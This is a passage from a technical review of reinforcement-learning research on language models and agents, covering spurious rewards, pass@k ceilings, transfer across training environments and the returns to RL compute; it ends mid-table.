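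*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, describes two rival explanations for why meaningless rewards can improve a model's scores. One is that the model had memorised the benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 reconstructed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. The other explanation is that strong models in general improve with such rewards, and the bias in GRPO is too small to matter. The review considers the question open.

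Shao and colleagues found that Llama and OLMo models mostly either gained nothing from meaningless rewards or got worse. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that training with coin-toss rewards raised one OLMo-2 checkpoint's accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even though the training prompts contained only random tokens and an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen and Llama models showed similar effects, so this is not confined to one model family.

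This is a serious problem for small-model studies, many of which use Qwen2.5 and old mathematics benchmarks. A 20-point rise in such a study does not show that the model learned anything from the tasks or the grader. A convincing study would include a run with random rewards, models from several families, and problems written after the models' training data ended. On AIME 2025, whose problems are that recent, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

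Memorisation also affects the pass@k comparisons. A base model that half remembers an answer may produce it once in 256 attempts, which would make its range look wider than it is. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing on programming problems from August 2024 to January 2025, so memorisation probably doesn't explain their whole result. The artificial tasks used by Zhang, Yuan, Krishnamurthy and their colleagues avoid the problem but are very unlike real work.

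### Agents that act over many steps

Yue and colleagues suggested that practice over many turns might get past the ceiling. It could, because gains on each step compound over a long job. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole job about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 98%, it will complete the job 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it would probably fail to complete the job even once in 1,024 attempts.

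Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, looked for this effect in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a search tool. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning (GRPO) on 200 problems and another by imitating expert solutions to the same problems. Each model then had 64 attempts per question, with up to five rounds of searching. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality.

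On the 100 sequential questions, the base model solved 77 at least once, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and the imitator solved 73. The base model was slightly ahead of the reinforcement-learning model on one attempt, 36.3% to 33.5%, but fell behind as attempts increased, the reverse of the pattern in mathematics.

Zhai and colleagues present this as proof that reinforcement learning extends what an agent can do, but the difference between 81 and 77 is weak evidence. The trained model gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On a set of mathematics problems that the training did not cover, each model solved three questions that the other did not, which suggests how much the results vary by chance. The comparison with imitation provides stronger evidence. Only the model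 trained through reinforcement learning could solve nine of the sequential questions, and only the model trained by imitation could solve one other. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

The model trained by imitation also varied its searches less. In 64 attempts at a question, it tried about 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 after reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues, by contrast, found that distillation widens a model's range. Their model learned from long reasoning by a much stronger model, while Zhai and colleagues' model learned from 200 examples built from the dataset's notes on which facts support each answer. Imitation can apparently widen or narrow a model's range, depending on what the model copies.

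*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* covers a wider range of tasks. Its four benchmarks include programming, database queries and FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. The trained agents kept their lead when given many attempts, but they were not better at individual steps. In the same situation, the trained agent chose the better action in only 46.8% of programming cases and 42.8% of FrozenLake cases.

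The trained agent's advantage lay in recovering from mistakes. After the researchers inserted a wrong action, it chose the better next step about two times in three. It then completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. Recovery takes time, so the advantage shrank or vanished when the agent had only a few turns. Treating all 50 steps as equally improved is therefore too simple, but the arithmetic still applies if each step includes the chance to notice and correct an error.

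The trained agent's individual actions were only slightly less likely under the base model than the base model's own actions. Over a whole successful attempt, however, these differences compounded, making the full sequence about 10^99 times as likely under the trained model as under the base model. This ratio overstates the change in ability because it covers all the agent's written reasoning, including harmless differences in phrasing. But it shows how a model can occasionally make each move in a successful attempt and still almost never produce the whole sequence.

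### Whether the ceiling can move

The evidence that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities is strongest on short, familiar problems that the base model already solves within a few hundred attempts. Reinforcement learning extends what a model can do when the tasks are slightly too hard for it and it already has the component skills. There is promising evidence that this also happens in agents, but it comes from models with a few billion parameters. No model in these experiments invented a method without a visible precursor, though none of the experiments used nearly as much RL compute as a leading laboratory does.

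Zhang and colleagues suggest testing a model repeatedly and choosing tasks that it fails at first but solves within k attempts. As the model improves, tasks it could not solve before would become solvable within k attempts. Their experiments do not test whether this works over many rounds. If it does, the original base model's pass@k is only the starting point, and the demand for new environments will continue.

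*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on tasks that combine skills also improves the individual skills, but training on the individual skills may not be enough for the combined task. This favours training an office agent in environments where it has to look up a customer, check a contract and then send the right invoice, rather than training it on each step separately.

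A model that lacks the component skills for a task will not gain them from more attempts at it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, spending part of a fixed amount of computation on mid-training before reinforcement learning improved results on the hardest problems by 10.8% compared with reinforcement learning alone. If a laboratory's model never succeeds in a new environment, improving its earlier training or building an easier task may therefore help more than running more rollouts.

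## Whether skills carry over beyond the environments trained on

A skill learned in training is worth more if it also works elsewhere. A model that has practised in a copy of one spreadsheet program might do better on spreadsheet tasks it has never seen, in other office software, or in a different kind of work, such as running a laboratory experiment. In order of increasing distance, these are transfer to new tasks in a trained environment, to new environments in a trained domain, and to new domains. A domain is a group of environments with similar tools and goals, though its boundaries are partly a matter of judgement.

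Researchers often write that a model "generalises" without specifying how far. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the evidence concerns transfer between similar tasks, such as from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay. Such evidence is a weak guide to whether skills transfer between less similar tasks, such as from shopping to mathematics.

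How far skills carry over affects how long laboratories will need to build environments. If practice helped only with new tasks in the same program, they would have to copy every program their customers use. If it helped throughout a domain, a sample of programs from each domain would be enough. If it helped in new domains, as Mechanize's founders predict for training across thousands of environments, a broad enough collection might one day cover most work. Strong transfer would therefore make today's environments more valuable, but laboratories could also stop needing new ones sooner.

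### New tasks in a trained environment

Transfer to new tasks in the same environment is large and fairly easy to produce. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in five settings: websites, a search tool, a crafting game, a grid world and a simulated science laboratory. They allowed only a few turns per attempt at first and raised the limit in stages, because training collapsed when they allowed long attempts from the start.

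The model gained an average of 33.65 points when tested in the same five settings. Its score rose from 1.5 to 50.5 in the science laboratory and from 42 to 91 in the crafting game. Gains were smaller in the less orderly settings, where the score rose from about 19 to 38 in search and from about 10 to 26 on websites. The website result is imprecise because the published percentages correspond to 13 successes in 50 tasks. Liu and colleagues, who kept training and test tasks separate within each environment, measured gains of 20 to 61 points.

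### New environments in a trained domain

DeepSeek ran one of the more informative tests of transfer to new environments. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how an AI agent built 1,827 environments containing 4,417 tasks. For a category such as trip planning, the agent gathered data from the internet into a database and wrote functions for querying it. It then wrote a simple task, a program to solve it and another to check the answer. The solving program could reach the data only through the functions, as a model in training would have to. Once the solution passed the check, the agent made the task harder step by step, adding functions as needed.

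One resulting task is to plan three days of travel from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan in total and have at least four stars. The conditions are looser for cheaper hotels. Finding a plan that meets all the conditions is laborious, but a program can easily check one. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. On a sample of 50 tasks, the earlier model V3.2-Exp solved 12% at the first attempt and GPT-5 solved 62%.

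To test transfer, the team took V3.2 after supervised fine-tuning and trained it with reinforcement learning on these tasks alone. It improved substantially on three outside benchmarks. One, τ²-bench, tests how well an agent serves customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The other two, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, test how well it uses tools connected through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. DeepSeek compared this model with V3.2-Exp and found that training an agent only in search and programming environments, as it had done with V3.2-Exp, did not improve results on these benchmarks.

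The two models may have differed in other ways, including the amount of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of environments. The invented tasks also resemble the benchmarks in that both require a model to complete tasks by calling functions it has not seen before. The improvement is therefore good evidence of transfer within tool use. Practice on search and programming did not help, which is evidence against transfer to new domains. This evidence comes from a much larger model than most academic studies use.

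DeepSeek trained the finished model on the invented tasks and about 81,000 others in search, programming and data analysis. It reports that the training included none of the environments or tools used in the following benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 77.2 | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| MCP-Universe | 38.6 | 45.9 | 47.9 |
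| MCP-Mark | 26.5 | 38.0 | 50.9 |
| Tool-Decathlon (long tasks across many applications) | 25.6 | 35.2 | 29.0 |

These scores measure how well the whole recipe worked on unfamiliar tools. The invented environments supplied only about 5% of the tasks, so we can't tell from the scores how much they contributed.

*Agent World Model* (2026) reports a similar experiment with smaller models, trained in 526 generated environments. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores rose from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3 (a test of function calling), from 26.4 to 33.5 on τ²-bench, and from 6.7 to 11.2 on MCP-Universe. On BFCLv3, the gain was 26.7 points on the simplest group of tasks and 1.1 on the hardest. During training, a wrongly formatted function call ended the attempt and incurred a penalty, so better formatting may explain some of the improvement on easy tasks.

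The team also tested a model trained on a rival collection, EnvScaler, which has 191 environments. That model did better on τ²-bench, at 39.4, but scored only 36.8 on BFCLv3, 17 points below the untrained model. The team suspects that the tasks used to build EnvScaler overlap with τ²-bench. A gain on one outside benchmark may thus come from similarity to the training tasks, so gains on several different benchmarks are better evidence that skills carry over.

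Surge AI, which sells environments, has reported smaller gains on tests that were less like the training tasks. It trained a model with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in environments named after Toolathlon (also called Tool-Decathlon). The model gained 17.3 points on held-out tasks of the same kind, 9.6 on Toolathlon, 5.3 on τ²-bench and 3.5 on a newer version of the function-calling test. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the ratios between these gains mean little, but their order is what one would expect if skills carried over less to less similar tasks.

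### New domains

A more ambitious test is whether practice on abstract problems makes a model better at practical work. In *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) turned programming problems into environments in which the model must call functions instead of writing a program. In one, it must find the number in a sorted list that is closest to a target, looking up only one entry at a time. After filtering, the collection had about 13,000 environments and more than 80,000 tasks. The table gives the results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

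| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 500 unseen CodeGym environments | 30.1 | 81.0 |
| τ-bench, retail customer service | 41.4 | 54.4 |
| τ-bench, airline customer service | 26.8 | 31.2 |
| τ²-bench | 24.7 | 30.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) | 66.8 | 80.8 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 24.2 | 29.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 70.0 | 71.2 |

The model gained 51 points in unseen environments of the kind it had trained on and an average of 7.3 on the six outside tests. It gained an average of 8.7 points on the two parts of τ-bench, which includes airline customer service. That is real transfer, because none of the training covered a similar subject. Du and colleagues noticed that the trained model planned further ahead before acting. They think tool use and household tasks improved more than reasoning because the workflows in those tasks are closer to CodeGym's.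 The skill that carried over seems to be working through a long task with tools, which several domains require.

The average gain outside the training environments was 2.8 points at 7 billion parameters, 7.3 at 32 billion and 4.1 at 72 billion, though the largest model trained for half as many updates. QwQ-32B, which had already learned to reason at length, gained only 2.4 points, and its score on logic puzzles fell by 3.3. Today's leading models also reason at length, so the headline gain of 8.7 points may overstate what they would gain from similar training.

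Some imitation training also produced transfer. When Du and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model to imitate 10,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, its outside average rose by 5.6 points, about three-quarters of the gain from reinforcement learning. The two methods did not use equal amounts of data, however, because reinforcement learning used roughly 400,000 attempts. Training the model to imitate action sequences taken from ready-made solution programs lowered the outside average by a point.

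Training a model in one environment can make it worse in others. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments at a time and tested it in all four. WebShop is an imitation shopping site, Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, and SciWorld is a simulated laboratory. Each row of the table gives the model's success rates after training in one environment.

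| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every score outside the trained environment fell. ALFWorld and SciWorld involve similar handling of objects, one in a house and the other in a laboratory, but training in ALFWorld cut success in SciWorld from 18% to 10%. Training in one environment was evidently not enough for skills to carry over even to a similar one.

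Developers can limit this damage. Liu and colleagues found that a model forgot less about an environment if its earlier supervised fine-tuning had included examples from that environment. Training in Sokoban reduced success in WebShop by 56% in a model without such examples and by 11% in a model with them. However, the model with the examples, which did not cover Sokoban, forgot more about Sokoban when the team trained it in other environments. DeepSeek trains on reasoning, agent tasks and general helpfulness in a single stage, partly to avoid forgetting. Large laboratories that mix many domains are therefore unlikely to see losses as severe as those in the table, but performance may still fall in a domain missing from the mixture.

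### More environments or more varied ones

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that adding tasks mainly improves a model's competence under one set of rules, whereas adding environments with different rules forces it to adapt. If so, training on ten tasks in each of a hundred programs would help a model more elsewhere than training on a thousand tasks in one spreadsheet program.

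*RLVE* (2025) introduces 400 environments that generate reasoning problems and raise the difficulty as the model improves. In experiments, training on more of them consistently improved performance in environments the model had not seen.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey from June 2026, describes the *RLVE* result as a scaling law and concludes that gains are log-linear in the number of environments but quickly level off if the environments lack variety. Log-linear means that each doubling of the number of environments adds about the same gain. If going from 100 environments to 200 adds two points, the next two points require 200 more environments and the two after that require 400. If every environment costs the same, each further point therefore costs more than the last, even before gains level off.

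The survey gives no number of environments at which the gains stop. *RLVE* used reasoning problems in 400 environments, so its results cannot show where gains would level off for a laboratory with thousands of simulated workplaces. BestHub's *Qwen3.5 Deep Dive* describes a curve from Alibaba on which Qwen3.5's agent scores rose steadily as the company expanded its training environments. This account is second-hand, and Alibaba made the tasks harder at the same time, so the curve does not isolate the effect of the number of environments.

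A cleaner test would hold the amount of training fixed and change only the variety. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) comes fairly close. It compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with one trained on 20,000 generated problems spread over four environments. The model with the more varied training did better on mathematics, which neither set covered, despite training on fewer problems. It also did better on programming when allowed ten attempts. But its problems were generated rather than real, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

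Varied training environments need not be realistic. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training in Sokoban harmed performance elsewhere less than training in the more lifelike ALFWorld did. They suggest that realism matters less than how much information the model has to take in at each step and how long a plan it has to make. They call this evidence indicative because they compared only four environments.

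They then tested the effect of the amount of information directly, by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the model saw in half of its attempts. This raised combined success in the other environments in all six comparisons, by between 6% and 33%. In 14 of the 15 individual results, though, the model still did worse than before reinforcement learning, so the added details mostly reduced forgetting. That is still useful, because adding irrelevant details costs much less than building a faithful copy of commercial software. Huang and colleagues cite a related argument that simple tasks in complex environments may teach more than complex tasks in simple ones.

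### What builders of environments report

People who sell environments also describe limited transfer. Chetan Rane, who leads Scale AI's products for agents and environments, told Kantrowitz that there was proof of "some amount of generalization" but also "fundamental limitations". He said models were diverging more than they had a year earlier, as some laboratories focused on coding and others on businesses or consumers. Kantrowitz expects one company's model to become good at accounting and another's at booking concert tickets.

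This kind of specialisation would be expected if most skills did not carry over far beyond the training tasks. It could also reflect commercial strategy, since a company may care more about some customers than others. Scale also benefits if transfer is limited, because laboratories must then keep ordering environments for each kind of work.

One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities, which would help explain why demand has moved towards workplace tasks. A researcher at a smaller laboratory wanted tasks to be similar enough to use the same skills. CodeGym's largest gains outside its training environments came where the workflows were most similar, which fits that advice. Neither interviewee gave measurements, and nobody outside the laboratories can check what they saw.

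### ARC-AGI-3 as a hard case

Ilya Sutskever's complaint that training aimed at evaluations produces narrow competence is hard to test with benchmarks that developers know well. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to avoid this problem by using unfamiliar games, in which players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games. According to the revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the best frontier model at the benchmark's release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Large-scale training in environments had not yet produced a model that could learn an unfamiliar game as people do.

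That changed within six months. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on ARC Prize's standard harness. The rise shows that models of this general kind can cope with unfamiliar games. It does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models come from different companies and differ in much more than their environments.

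How far the skill carried over depends on what the models had practised. ARC Prize calculates these scores on unpublished games, which makes simple memorisation unlikely. But a developer could still build thousands of similar games for training, and the benchmark's prominence gives laboratories a motive to do so. Researchers already commonly train models on games, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* cites a study in which the variety of games determined how well training carried over to tests of visual reasoning.

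It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Anthropic did so. If GPT-6 Astra practised on many small puzzle games, its score shows transfer to new environments within a domain it was trained on. If it practised only on programming and office work, its score is by far the strongest evidence of transfer to a new domain. A list of the kinds of games used in its training would help settle this, as would a test of the same model trained without them.

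The result also depends on the harness. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the context window, 37 points higher with no change to the model's weights. DeepSeek found a similar effect on BrowseComp, the web research benchmark, where V3.2's score rose from 51.4 to 67.6 when the software cleared old tool calls as the context filled. A model may therefore fail at an unfamiliar task it could learn because it loses track of what it learned earlier in the attempt.

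A model can also perform poorly in a harness it did not train with, as the K2 results showed. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that developers often vary the tasks and environments but keep the same harness, and proposes varying the harness too. The problem is not universal, since DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 72 and 74 on SWE-bench Verified in several harnesses.

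### Which distances are demonstrated

It is well established that models can apply skills learned in an environment to new tasks in that environment. Research has also shown that skills can carry over to new environments in the same domain, at least for tool use, when a model trains across hundreds or thousands of varied environments. The evidence is weaker for difficult tasks, where *Agent World Model* found much smaller gains.

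The evidence supports only modest transfer to new domains, mainly where the new work calls for the same habits as the old. DeepSeek's training on search and programming did not help with other tools, and Liu and colleagues' training on a single environment harmed performance. ARC-AGI-3 could change this assessment, but only if the models had not been trained on similar games.

A lab can therefore probably skip training on many programs within a domain it already covers well, but it still has to train for each important domain. This is closer to slowly adding skills one at a time than to a GPT-3 moment, although each addition can cover a whole family of software.

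## What more reinforcement-learning compute buys

A laboratory with good environments still has to pay for the rollouts. Patel complained that no well-established public trend shows how much a given increase in RL compute improves a model. The philosopher Toby Ord tried to estimate one in his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, which concludes that the returns are poor and that laboratories had nearly run out of cheap ways to increase RL compute.

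### Two slopes from OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both compute axes were logarithmic, and each covered a factor of about 100, but OpenAI had removed the numbers from them.

The graphs show that 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times as much training compute raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. Ord reads the training slope as half the inference slope. By that reading, raising the score from 20% to 80% through training would take four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times as much RL compute.

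His exact readings give a smaller figure. If 100 times as much compute adds 33 points, adding 60 points takes 3.6 factors of ten, or about 4,300 times as much. A later chart, from the launch of o3, covers a 10,000-fold increase in compute and shows a rise from about 26% to 88% on another version of AIME. At that rate, a 60-point gain would take about 7,400 times as much compute. So 10,000 is a fair round number for what the charts show.

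Ord also compared finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance. This fits the rule, because three is roughly the square root of ten. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on SWE-bench and the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. Ord thinks another tenfold increase in RL compute would explain this. But OpenAI has not said how much RL compute it used for GPT-5, so this comparison cannot confirm the rule.

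The training slope may even overstate the gains from reinforcement learning. If o1's answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, some of its improvement came from extra inference compute. Ord had earlier found that the first reasoning models could make good use of about 30 times as much reasoning as their base models, and that this extra length raised scores far more than training did at a fixed length. Longer answers cost the developer money every time someone uses the model, whereas training is a one-time cost.

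### From 100 times to a million times

Ord then asks how much more RL compute would match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each generation used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Jones (2021) and Epoch AI estimate that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, or three factors of ten. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so it needs six, or about a million times as much compute.

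Ord calls this an educated guess, and small errors in such a chain of estimates have large effects. If reinforcement learning needed one and a half times as many factors of ten as inference, instead of twice as many, the result would be about 30,000 rather than a million. The estimates also come from different kinds of system, since Jones studied programs that play a board game. The charts are reasonable evidence that scaling up RL compute improved AIME scores less than scaling up inference compute did in 2024 and 2025, but they are weak evidence for the figure of a million.

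### Why the early increases were cheap

Poor returns did not matter much while laboratories spent so little on reinforcement learning (RL). The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and increases RL compute tenfold in each row.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
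| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Raising reinforcement-learning compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds only 9% to the total cost of training. By Ord's rule, this improves the model as much as tripling the length of every answer would. Raising it from the same amount as pretraining compute to ten times that amount brings the same improvement but multiplies the total cost by 5.5.

A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He estimated that RL compute had by then grown about a million-fold while at most doubling total training compute. Another million-fold increase from Grok 4's level would require a million data centres the size of Grok 4's, which held 200,000 chips, and five years of the world's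 electricity. He expected another tenfold increase to bring perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5, after which scaling RL would no longer be cheap.

More reinforcement learning can be worthwhile even when it requires much more compute. Going from 1 unit to 10 takes 9 extra units, while getting the same improvement from longer answers would triple the compute needed to run the model. The extra training therefore uses less compute overall if running the model would otherwise take more than 4.5 units over its lifetime. That threshold is a little over twice the 2 units already used for training, and Ord notes that leading developers spend more on running their models than on training them. A heavily used model might therefore justify this tenfold increase, though the next one would take 90 more units.

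### One bit per rollout

Ord links the poor returns to how little a model learns from a score. If a grader marks each rollout only as a pass or a fail, the result carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 2%, the average is about 0.14 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected failure. A pretraining text as long as an average rollout in *MiMo-V2.6* would have more than 110,000 tokens, each giving the model a correct answer to learn from. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining for the same computation.

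That explains why reinforcement learning takes so much computation, but not why its slope is shallow. If every gain took 10,000 times as much computation, the curve on a logarithmic chart would shift right but stay just as steep. The slope becomes shallower only if the information per unit of computation keeps falling during training.

Longer rollouts could cause this. Suppose their length grows in proportion to the number of updates so far. Ten times as many updates then take about 100 times as much computation, because each update uses about ten times as much on average. If progress depends on the logarithm of the number of updates, the longer rollouts alone halve the slope of progress against the logarithm of computation.

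Developers can limit the growth of rollouts during training. Xiaomi spent 12.7% of the larger model's RL budget on grading, which included ranking the successful attempts at a task by quality. It tested the ranking on its smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, using only coding tasks. Without the ranking, rollouts grew quickly, more of them hit the length limit, and the gains became hard to sustain. When Xiaomi used the ranking, the number of turns stayed roughly stable and the pass rate was still improving at update 52.

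Bit counts also don't reflect what the information is about. Much of the information in ordinary text concerns phrasing and incidental facts, whereas one bit from a grader can identify which of two long repair attempts fixed a bug.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees with Ord that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, extra inference compute often seems more efficient than extra RL compute. It also agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. But some tasks are beyond an untrained model however long it thinks, and for those the two kinds of compute are not substitutes.

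Epoch AI doubts the 10,000-fold figure because it rests on a few points plotted on axes without numbers. It also expects the slope to have improved since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was a small part of the total cost, and better algorithms and more varied environments have probably raised the returns since then. As an example, Epoch cites ScaleRL, a training recipe from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). On comparable tests, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, though those tests used far less computation than OpenAI did.

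A slope twice as steep would halve the number of factors of ten needed, so Ord's millionfold increase would become a thousandfold one. That would still multiply the cost of training by about 500 for a laboratory already at Grok 4's ratio, and by about 11 for one spending 1% as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

The cost of getting the same result from long answers has been falling. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. The newer model charged more per token, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, for AI in general, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls 5 to 10 times a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs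 $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

Epoch AI warns that this may overstate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. The falling price helps people who want last year's capability more than it helps a laboratory trying to exceed this year's. The price drop weakens Ord's claim that users face a lasting burden, but it does not show that more RL compute brings good returns.

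Inference compute has diminishing returns too. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with between 100,000 and 100 million tokens. The agents kept improving, but each tenfold increase in tokens eventually brought a smaller gain than the last. Past a certain point, starting a fresh attempt helped more than continuing the old one. Ord's inference slope comes from short mathematics problems, so it may overstate the gains on long agent tasks.

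### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues provide what OpenAI's charts lack, with labelled axes and predictions that they then tested. They fit the model's success rate R after an amount of computation C to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, close to the value reported for ScaleRL, the model has made 50% of its gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that computation, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times. Near C_mid, the curve looks like a straight line when computation is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Ord presumes that OpenAI's charts show this part of the curve.

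The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Its largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. A prediction for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, also held when the team extended that model's run from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. A better training objective, larger batches, longer answers and a larger model also raised it. The larger model, Scout, exceeded the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute the smaller model used.

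Other choices, such as the schedule for generating rollouts and updating the model, mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. Dividing advantages by a group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, had little effect on either the speed or the ceiling. It wasn't always clear whether a choice affected the ceiling or only the speed. Dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling in an early test. But when the team removed components from the full recipe one at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling at different speeds.

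These results do not cover agents, because the team left tasks with many turns to future work. It trained mainly on about 53,000 mathematics problems and added programming in one experiment. More computation meant more passes through the same problems, and the team measured the success rate on 1,000 problems held back from the same set. The ceiling is therefore the most that one model can get from one collection of tasks. The study did not test what happens when a laboratory keeps adding new environments.

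### Straight lines and plateaus

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether early results show that performance will level off. They trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on mathematics and the other on mathematics and code. They fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to results from the first 200 updates, then continued training to update 350, which took nearly twice as much computation in total.

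Over the first 200 updates, the straight line and the S-curve often fitted almost equally well. In the extra training, the mathematics model stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on both subjects levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics benchmarks but much less reliable for coding and planning. A short, straight training curve is therefore poor evidence about the effect of the next tenfold increase in compute, and even poorer evidence about the next six.

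Cheng and colleagues also cite Meta's report that its Muse Spark model improved log-linearly with the number of RL steps. This is a useful sign from a large developer, but the improvement is in scores on the training tasks and is measured against steps rather than computation. Later steps use more computation if rollouts grow longer.

The gains from more RL compute also depend on the base model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where small models can learn a lot with little compute. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations as reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of RL compute, and rose more steeply for models with more pretraining. A 1-billion-parameter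 language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

For a 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share of computation to devote to reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew. Ord's exchange rates treat pretraining and reinforcement learning as substitutes, but in these experiments pretraining made reinforcement learning more productive. A laboratory that increases both might therefore do better than his rates imply. The advantage was mainly in accuracy on a single attempt. When the larger chess models had 16 attempts per puzzle, more reinforcement learning barely helped, and more pretraining often helped more.

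### New environments or more rollouts

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, ask what a laboratory should do with extra computation. It could run more rollouts of each task, add tasks, or add environments with different tools, rules or graders. They varied each of these separately over a 32-fold range, mostly with Qwen models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, and measured how fast errors fell. Their measure of error is the negative logarithm of the success rate. They fitted it to

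error = floor + K × D^(−α)

where D is the number of rollouts per task, tasks or environments, and K is a constant. A larger α means faster improvement. The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, with the increase in D needed to halve the part of the error above the floor.

| What increases | α | Increase needed to halve the error above the floor |
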